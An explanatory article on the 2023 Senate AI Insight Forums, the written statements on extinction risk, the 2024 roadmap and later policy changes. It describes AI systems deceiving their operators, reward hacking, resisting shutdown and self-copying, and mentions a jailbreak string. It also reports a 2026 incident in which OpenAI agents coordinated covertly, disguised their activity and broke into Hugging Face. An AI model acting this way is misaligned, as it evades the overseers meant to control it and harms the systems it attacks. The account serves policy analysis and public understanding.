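# Written statements submitted to the Schumer AI Insight Forums

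## The nine forums, their written record and the Senate roadmap

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held with invited experts between September and December 2023. He hosted them with two Republican senators, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and a Democratic senator, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The guests included company heads, researchers, investors, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Most of them also submitted short written statements, which are the fullest public record of what the Senate heard. In May 2024 the four hosts published a policy roadmap that drew on the meetings.

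Schumer announced the plan in June 2023. At an ordinary committee hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each senator has five minutes for questions, often on a different issue from the senator before. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer argued that this format would not produce good AI policy. He said Congress had little legislative history to work from, experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask, and the technology would have changed by the time anyone acted. He wanted people who disagreed to debate at one table while senators listened, though committees would still write the bills.

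The hosts called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The appendix to their roadmap lists the participants in every forum and links to statements. The last two columns below show the number of participants and linked statements.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Topic | People listed | Statements linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | September 13 | Inaugural forum | 31 | 0 |
| 2 | October 24 | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 | 20 |
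| 3 | November 1 | AI and the workforce | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses of AI | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | 16 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | 21 |

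The first forum drew nearly all the attention because Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman attended. The hosts moderated. Other senators could attend but not speak or ask questions, as Axios (2023) reported the day before. Each guest had three minutes on a subject of their choice, and a group discussion followed, according to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, everyone raised a hand. But they disagreed about licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing certain AI systems. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed it in the same discussion, while other companies favored it.

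Later forums were shorter and looser. The fourth lasted two hours and had sixteen participants, some of whom told Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, that they had felt rushed. In the publication's running account of the series, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) reports that Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all seventeen participants to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities that very advanced AI ends in disaster or turns out well.

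Fewer senators also attended the later forums. More than 65 came to the first. Miller names two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risk, and five for the ninth. So most senators who know what the experts said about extinction or autonomous weapons probably learned it from their staff or the written statements.

### Complaints about secrecy and the guest list

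Critics in both parties objected before the first forum was over. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and regretted that it was not a public hearing (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why the press had to stay outside. Schumer answered that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation and said that some later forums would be shared with the public (Washington Examiner, 2023, *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation*), but all nine stayed private.

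People from rival companies may well concede things in private that they would not say on camera, but it is doubtful how much the first forum gained from being closed. Several executives repeated their positions to reporters in the corridor, and the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that prepared remarks from chief executives do little for lawmakers who want to dig into an issue without looking uninformed. The case for privacy is stronger for the later sessions, which were more conversational, though fewer cameras were waiting outside them.

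The second complaint was about who was invited. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the combined net worth of the first forum's guests at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. Miller estimated that about 60 percent of the guests came from high-profile technology companies. Deborah Raji, the only academic invited that day, was less critical and told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organizers had been careful about balance.

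The numbers support West on the first and last forums, but less on the ones in between. At the last forum, two civil liberties groups and one union were among 21 participants, most of them from technology and defense. After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions) and 14 from universities.

### What the written statements are, and how many survive

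According to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), the organizers asked participants for up to five pages before the event. The statements were unsworn, and no senator questioned participants about them in public. Some organizations have since called them "testimony", which overstates their standing. They are not transcripts either, since a participant might write five pages on one subject and speak for three minutes on another.

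Schumer's office posted the statements on his Senate website, and many authors' organizations also posted copies, as the Center for American Progress (2023) did with *Patrick Gaspard’s Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*.

The record is almost complete for the second through ninth forums. The roadmap's appendix lists 143 attendances at these forums and links to 140 statements. It has no linked statement from the economist Tyler Cowen for the second forum, Claude Cummings of the Communications Workers of America for the third, or Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, for the eighth. It does link to Ballantyne's statement for the second forum.

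The Senate's own web pages are less complete. The Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 participants, while Miller counted 17. It omits Ballantyne and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese technology whose statement the appendix links. The page for the second forum leaves out the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known advocates of a pause in AI development, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The appendix includes both.

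Miller and the appendix also differ slightly on who represented some organizations. For the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum, Miller lists Janelle Jones, while the appendix lists her colleague Alvin Velazquez and includes his statement. The two sources also name different people for the trial lawyers' association at the sixth forum. A statement is therefore better evidence of an organization's position than of who spoke.

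The first forum is the most famous of the nine but has the thinnest record. The appendix links no statements from it, so accounts of what its guests argued have to come from press reports. At least one statement exists, *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (Murguía, 2023), dated September 13 and published by the Latino civil rights organization UnidosUS, of which she is president. If Musk, Altman or Zuckerberg wrote anything for the forum, it is not in the Senate's collection.

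Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests for the whole series, but the appendix has 174 entries because it includes nine people at the first forum who came from the same organization as another guest, such as Nick Clegg alongside Zuckerberg. Schumer had asked guests who could not stay for the afternoon to send a senior deputy. A few people also appear at two forums.

Some terms recur in the statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, and existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.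 An open model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download; many statements call such models open source. Section 230 is the US law that generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, and participants disagreed about whether it protects a company whose chatbot writes the content.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, came out on May 15, 2024. It is 31 pages long, nearly a third of which is appendix, and contains no bill. The four senators mostly ask Senate committees to act, and how strongly they word these requests varies greatly by subject.

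The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group is firmest about money. It wants federal spending on non-defense AI research and development to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with emergency appropriations to close the gap in the meantime. It also backs the CREATE AI Act, a bill to create a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers. The $32 billion figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal advisory body. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, Schumer mentioned after the first forum that one person in the room had asked for that sum. According to the roadmap's summary of the second forum, all attendees agreed on it.

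The senators also support a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would cover consent, data security, data brokers and limits on how much data companies collect.

The senators are much more tentative about testing. They encourage companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fail industry standards. They leave it to committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when, if ever, the law should require an evaluation before release. They favor rules based on what a system can do, rather than only on its size or the computing power behind it. They propose neither licensing nor a new AI agency.

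The roadmap discusses AGI in its chapter on national security. The senators note that nobody agrees on a definition, then ask committees to find a better one, estimate how likely AGI is and how large its risks would be, and base policy on that analysis. Two nearby requests are more concrete than anything in the chapter on AI risks. The senators ask committees to work out when export controls should apply to powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as it does nuclear secrets.

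For workers, the senators recommend retraining, consultation with unions and other groups as companies develop and deploy AI, and better federal statistics on automation. They also want a policy framework for the possibility that general-purpose AI displaces people on a large scale. They ask committees to consider whether new liability standards are needed. The dispute over Section 230 took up much of the sixth forum's discussion of liability, but the roadmap doesn't mention that provision. The only "Section 230" it cites is a provision on digital engineering careers in a 2019 defense law.

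The roadmap makes almost no visible use of the written statements, and none of its recommendations cites one. Its appendix summarizes each forum in one paragraph and attributes views to "some participants" or "many participants". The summary of the eighth forum states that concern about catastrophe "varied substantially" but does not identify who was worried or explain why.

### Reception, and what Congress did

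Industry welcomed the roadmap. IBM's Krishna promised to help carry it out, and Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised the absence of "AI scaremongering". Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected these reactions and many more hostile ones from civil society. Amba Kak and West of AI Now called the forums a "stalling tactic". Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, who had taken part in the eighth forum, complained that the white paper was full of things for Congress to "consider" or "explore". The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix.

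Haven's description is fair to most of the text, but not to the parts on research money and privacy. The American Civil Liberties Union was also a little unfair. Its counsel Cody Venzke wrote that on discrimination the roadmap "merely" acknowledges that some people have concerns. In the same chapter, the senators also say that AI must not violate existing antidiscrimination law and that regulators need access to the information required to enforce it. But the chapter offers no new protection, which was Venzke's larger point. It is hard to show that the forums delayed Congress, since the hosts had said from the start that committees would do the legislating, and committees kept holding AI hearings during the series.

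The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, was friendlier to the roadmap than most. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, its president, Tegmark (2024), applauded the senators for recognizing the risks of AGI but said the United States was already far behind Europe and needed binding rules soon. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, disliked the passages Tegmark welcomed and thought the roadmap's ideas on export controls and classification responded to "overhyped" fears.

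After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he meant to pass legislation within months. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive privacy law, the CREATE AI Act or the emergency research funding, and the pending bills lapsed. The Take It Down Act, a narrower measure, became law in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had supported considering legislation of that kind.

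## Statements that warned of human extinction

In their written statements for the eighth forum, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon each warned that people could lose control of AI and that this could endanger the whole species. Max Tegmark had given the same warning in October, at the forum on innovation. Tegmark, Russell and Bourgon wrote of extinction, while Bengio wrote that losing control "could jeopardize all of humanity". All four wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI systems before release. They disagreed about whether anyone should be building very advanced AI.

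The warning met some resistance. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that when Tegmark tried to bring up superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task, a fellow speaker recommended leaving it alone. In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Schumer says that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected.

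### Tegmark's case against superintelligence

In March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model. The proposed pause did not cover AI development in general, a point many headlines missed. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) tried to clarify the distinction by sorting AI into three classes. Narrow systems do one task or work in one field. Controllable general-purpose systems handle many tasks, up to about the level of the brightest people and perhaps beyond it in some fields. Uncontrollable systems, which Tegmark also called "superintelligence", far exceed people at virtually everything.

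He argued against building superintelligence because its benefits would not justify its risks. Narrow, controllable systems had already helped medicine, logistics and weather forecasting, and he cited unnamed experts who believed further work on the AI of 2023 could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet thought of. Superintelligence would therefore add little while bringing a risk of extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that May. He wrote that companies were pursuing it anyway because investors and profits push them to build the most powerful system they can.

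This argument depends on its claim about benefits, which now looks weaker. Later models write software and prove theorems that were far beyond GPT-4, so the systems of 2023 were well short of the limit of what AI could usefully do. Tegmark could answer that the newer models are still controllable general-purpose AI. Perhaps they are, but someone would have to show that they are controllable, and much of the debate at the eighth forum was about that.

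His definition of superintelligent systems also makes his licensing condition impossible to meet. He wrote that they "by definition cannot be understood or effectively controlled", and asked the government to license none of them until it was certain it could keep them in check. The request makes more sense as a ban that lasts until someone shows how to control such a system.

Tegmark used nuclear power as an example to answer senators who feared that rules would hold American companies back. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a mechanical failure that poorly trained staff made worse. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had known about the design flaw but had not told customers. The United States then authorized no new nuclear plant for over 30 years, and Tegmark argued that weak regulation had crippled the industry.

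Utilities had been canceling reactor orders for years before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The accident is a good argument for training operators and for making companies share what they know about faults. It is a weaker argument for licensing, Tegmark's first request, because the plant already had a federal license.

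Under his licensing system, independent auditors would examine highly capable general-purpose AI before anyone deployed it, along with narrow AI for risky uses such as critical infrastructure. The developer would have to prove the system suitable. The audit would also cover the danger of publishing a model's weights, since nobody can take them back afterwards. His other four recommendations were:

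- mandatory cybersecurity standards, backed by registration of large computing purchases and large training runs
- a central federal authority for general-purpose AI
- liability for developers, with a clarification that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content
- more federal money for safety research

### How an AI system could come to have harmful goals

Tegmark mostly took it for granted that people could not control superintelligence. Russell and Bengio explained how control could fail.

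Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on AI for over 40 years. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) starts from the field's usual idea of an intelligent machine, one whose actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination, and they can get it wrong. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He writes that social media algorithms that maximize clicks learn to manipulate and polarize their users, even though they are very simple programs. A more intelligent system with a badly chosen objective could also acquire more resources, deceive people about its intentions and take steps to keep them from interfering.

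An AI system would not need to be conscious to pose this danger, which Russell compared to losing a chess game against a more competent program. It would not need a body either, because AI could already send email, buy goods online (including made-to-order DNA) and hire people to do the rest.

He thought language models made the problem worse because nobody chooses their objectives. Developers train them to imitate people, so they may absorb human goals, and no one can tell which ones or when they might become active. This account was incomplete even in 2023, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT with rewards based on human ratings of its answers, which brings it closer to the kind of system that worried Bengio.

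Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) describes ways an autonomous AI system could end up with a harmful goal. Someone might give it one by telling it to put its own survival first. Bengio notes that some researchers openly want AI to replace humanity, and he thinks acting on this wish should be a crime. Developers might also try to build in safety constraints and fail. His example is a string of characters that, typed before a request, got ChatGPT to answer questions it would normally refuse.

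In the last route, developers train a system by rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad behavior, because no one can state human morality as a formula. They cannot check which goals this produces. The system might adopt the reward itself as its goal and take control from its operators to give itself that reward. Bengio called this reward hacking.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. The string of characters is evidence of a weak safeguard more than of a harmful goal, since the user wanted the forbidden answer. Bengio also wrote that theoretical results show reward hacking "happens if an AI trained with rewards is capable enough". That claim is too strong, because such results depend on assumptions about how a system learns and plans, and he did not say whether language models meet them.

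In all three routes, the system would have a reason to avoid being shut down. Bengio thought it might copy itself around the world like a computer worm, or plant security holes in communication networks and financial systems.

He also described a slower loss of control that happens without AI rebelling. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, organizations let it make more decisions to keep up with competitors, and checking those decisions takes too much effort. This is probably the easiest part of his statement to accept, because it depends on ordinary competition and not on an AI system's goals. But it is also further from catastrophe, because an organization can usually take back the decisions it has handed over, unless something stops it.

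### Proof of safety, red lines and the off-switch

Russell and Bengio both asked mainly that developers be required to show a regulator that a powerful system is safe, as drug companies do with new medicines. Russell wanted this before release, and Bengio wanted it before full training as well. Bengio argued that companies have little reason to pay for safety research if the government has to find the dangers, but will gather evidence of safety if they cannot sell their products without it.

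Both men's requirements would be hard to meet, because they had just explained that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably safe. Bengio's is especially hard, since he accepted that developers often do not know an advanced system's properties until they have built it. He proposed that regulators use computing power as a stand-in for those properties, watching systems whose training takes a great deal of it and adjusting the threshold as the technology becomes more efficient.

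Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement and suggested starting with behavior that almost nobody would defend. Developers would have to prove that a system would not cross certain "red lines". His examples were a system copying itself or breaking into other computer systems, divulging classified information that matters to national security, and defaming real people. The provider of a system that crossed a line would have to take it off the market immediately and might face a fine. Russell said that meeting these conditions would not make a system harmless, but he expected the research needed to meet them to make AI more predictable.

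Read literally, Russell's red line on defamation would have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023, because language models were, as he mentioned, already defaming real people. His rule for open models would require every copy to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. But he also wrote that removing the safety training from an open model is trivially easy, and someone who can do that can presumably delete the shutdown code.

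The regulator Bengio proposed would have a one-way off-switch for the most advanced AI systems. He intended the switch partly for developers who give a system harmful instructions and partly for those who find a system too profitable to turn off. It would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, and he presented it as one of several layers of defense.

He wanted governments to track frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the hardware needed to train them, much as they track uranium. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether a company could release a powerful model openly.

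Bengio's most unusual proposal was a group of government-funded, non-profit AI laboratories in several democracies. They would work on alignment and defenses against dangerous AI. If one laboratory's AGI escaped control or fell into the wrong hands, the others could use theirs to help contain it. He wanted several laboratories because a single one far ahead of the rest would concentrate power and leave no backup if it failed.

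### Bourgon's case that extinction is the likeliest outcome

Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He made the boldest claim of the four, that human-level AI might arrive within a decade, possibly within a few years, and that AI would keep improving after that. Once people automate a task such as chess, computers soon surpass them for good, and he expected the same for scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power.

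Bourgon argued that less intelligent beings have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Humans have driven many species extinct by pursuing goals that conflicted with theirs, without hating them. To avoid the same fate, people would have to make AI share their goals, which requires a deep understanding of how it works. Nobody has that understanding, because developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing each part. After more than a decade of research, MIRI judged that alignment was nowhere near solved and might take generations. Bourgon concluded that human extinction is the most likely outcome if smarter-than-human AI comes first.

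This claim applies only if developers go ahead too early, so it does not conflict with the lower p(doom) he gave at the forum, which was in the double digits. He told Miller that he did not think much about the exact number, since the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell rejected Schumer's question because he thought doom depended on people's choices and should not be forecast like the weather.

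The argument has gaps. Chess has clear results and unlimited practice games, while persuasion and politics have neither, so superhuman chess programs are limited evidence about those tasks. Bourgon also spent most of his five pages on why people would lose control and little on why everyone would then die. For that step he relied on the comparison with extinct animals, which shows that extinction can happen without hostility. But many species have survived alongside humans, so the comparison is not enough to support "most likely."

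In the near term, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which would have the power to halt development in a national security emergency. Later, he wanted a federal office to license frontier development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to report such tests, but Bourgon (2023) noted in a footnote to *Written statement* that it did not clearly require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing.

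The larger request was for an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it on their territory, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would enforce this by controlling chips. The United States would start a registry showing where advanced AI chips are, who owns them and what they are for, and the coalition would use export controls to keep other countries from buying or making them. Eventually all frontier hardware would be kept in a limited number of monitored data centers, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need scarce chips, and on China either joining or being unable to make enough of its own.

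### Whether to build it at all

The four proposals overlap enough to look like one program, but they would allow very different things.

| Author | Who could build smarter-than-human AI | What a developer would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark | Nobody, until adequate controls are certain | Pass an independent audit and get a license before deployment |
| Bengio | Developers that can show it is safe, including public laboratories | Provide evidence of safety before full training and deployment |
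| Russell | Developers that can show it is safe | Prove before release that the system will not cross red lines |
| Bourgon | Nobody, until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe | Test for dangerous capabilities now, and get a license for frontier work later |

The sharpest conflict is between Bengio and Bourgon. Bengio feared that a reckless government or company would build dangerous AI regardless of the rules, so he wanted public laboratories in democracies to build aligned AI for defense. Bourgon's coalition would require those laboratories to stop short of smarter-than-human AI. Bengio recognized the danger in his idea and warned against starting a race before there was more progress on control, but governments that build AGI to defend against it may start one anyway.

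Placing the burden of proof on developers might work much like a ban for some time. If no developer can show that a very powerful system is safe, none can get permission, and Russell's and Bengio's proposals would have much the same effect as Tegmark's and Bourgon's. They would still differ on what ends the ban. A single company with good evidence could satisfy Bengio's regulator, whereas Bourgon wanted a consensus among scientists.

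All of these statements assumed that AI would become very powerful fairly soon and that its goals could go wrong in ways its developers would not notice. Other participants at the eighth forum rejected this view. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng, for example, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*.

### Warnings from other participants

Other statements raised the possibility of catastrophe, usually without focusing on extinction. Mackenzie Arnold (2023) of the Legal Priorities Project, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, written for the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, proposed strict liability for AI developers whose systems helped cause any harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would be liable even if they had not been careless. Arnold proposed the same rule for models that copy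 themselves, alter themselves or pursue goals of their own, though he acknowledged that the systems of 2023 had not shown such behavior.

Okezue Bell represented the civil society group Fidutam at the eighth forum. In *AI Insight Forum Statement*, he accepted AGI as a possible doomsday scenario but complained that wealthy backers of long-term AI safety were drawing support away from work on discrimination. He argued that Congress could deal with both, and that fixing problems such as biased predictive policing would help with alignment later.

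At the fourth forum, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich used the word "catastrophic" for fatal errors on a much smaller scale than extinction, such as an autonomous weapon mistaking a civilian in a wheelchair for a soldier in a vehicle.

### The requests in late 2026

The senators left licensing out of their roadmap, and Congress has not enacted it since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its requirement to report very large training runs, which Bengio had called an important first step.

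Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they handle severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

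None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The Illinois audits come closest to Tegmark's first recommendation, but they are yearly checks on a company, whereas he wanted an audit to determine whether a system could be deployed at all. The laws also do not place on developers the burden of proof that Bengio and Russell wanted.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover AI systems that already exist. A ban has to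 take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, so it needs a legal test to identify the systems leading to one, a drafting problem that Tegmark and Bourgon never had to solve.

Something very like Russell's first red line was crossed in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of the research nonprofit METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Defense One (2026) reports that hundreds of them worked together and disguised what they were doing.

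The break-in was far less serious than extinction, and it does not show that people have permanently lost control of AI. But OpenAI could not truthfully have given Russell the proof he wanted about those agents. His rule still might not have prevented the attack, because he asked for proof only before release and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Bengio's requirement would have applied earlier, before full training.

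California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Under the strict liability Arnold proposed, a victim such as Hugging Face could claim damages without showing that the safeguards were inadequate.

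## Statements that called catastrophe manageable or unlikely

Other guests at the eighth forum were less alarmed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build frontier models, each sent a senior employee who thought AI could cause a catastrophe and described how his company meant to prevent one. The skeptics, including Ng and the investor Martin Casado, worried more about warnings of catastrophe, and the laws those warnings might lead to, than about catastrophe itself.

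### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, based his concern on the trend in AI progress. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) attributes that progress to training data, computing power and better algorithms. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with size and training data. Training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so Kaplan saw plenty of room to scale further. He thought the effects might rival those of the industrial revolution, though he admitted that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong.

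Scaling laws predict a model's overall performance better than its particular abilities, so a company could know roughly how much better its next model would be without knowing what new dangers it would bring. Kaplan mentioned that language models had already shown surprising behavior, including deception.

Kaplan's answer was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had published that September. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models that could do more harm required stricter security and stronger evidence that they were safe. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause training. Kaplan expected this to give Anthropic a commercial reason to solve safety problems, since it could not train the next model until it had. He hoped for a "race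 to the top" if rivals adopted similar policies.

Kaplan also defended building frontier models, arguing that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, so safety researchers would need such systems to study them. He conceded that this work could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. He thought the most promising way to train safe systems was to reward each step of their work instead of the final outcome, but developers have since trained many reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers.

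Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company had set up to study catastrophic risk. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) describes "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually more powerful systems and learning from how people misuse them. This works best for harms that start small. Nobody can safely learn about a catastrophe by waiting for one to happen, and Mądry's team was also supposed to forecast dangers so that OpenAI could prepare for them.

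The team would track four risks:

- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- models acting autonomously

OpenAI would also look for dangers that nobody had thought of yet. It was writing a Preparedness Framework with thresholds that would trigger changes in how it secured, developed and released models. Mądry did not say where the thresholds would be.

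Neither man asked Congress for a specific law. Kaplan offered company policies like Anthropic's as a prototype for later regulation, and Mądry referred to voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing in May that he favored licensing.

### How the two policies changed

Anthropic originally promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the federal government had been slow to act on safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

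The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must at least match their precautions.

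Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, although the pressure to cut corners would be greatest then and Kaplan's version would still have required a pause. Anthropic replies that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments.

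Kaplan was right to see the policy as a prototype. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and the state laws on frontier AI draw on the same idea.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay a model anyway, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors at least did not punish it for a short pause.

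OpenAI also changed its framework in April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's risks and said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service, Fortune (2025) reported. It also said it might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in July 2026.

A month later, OpenAI paused development, as the framework required, because it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company stopped about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold.

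OpenAI's forecasting did less well. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face that July because it had underestimated what the model could do, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need.

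Both companies now want more than voluntary policies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for federal legislation on risk assessment, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but according to Johnson he suggested that a federal center could decide when a pause in training is warranted. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Bengio asked the Senate for something similar in 2023, while OpenAI made no requests in its own statement.

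### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Of the forum's participants, Rocco Casagrande had the most direct evidence of danger. Anthropic had asked his biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, to test its models. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) reports that his staff put several dozen questions about biological weapons to leading models, each at least ten times because the answers varied. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, which left Casagrande "surprised and dismayed".

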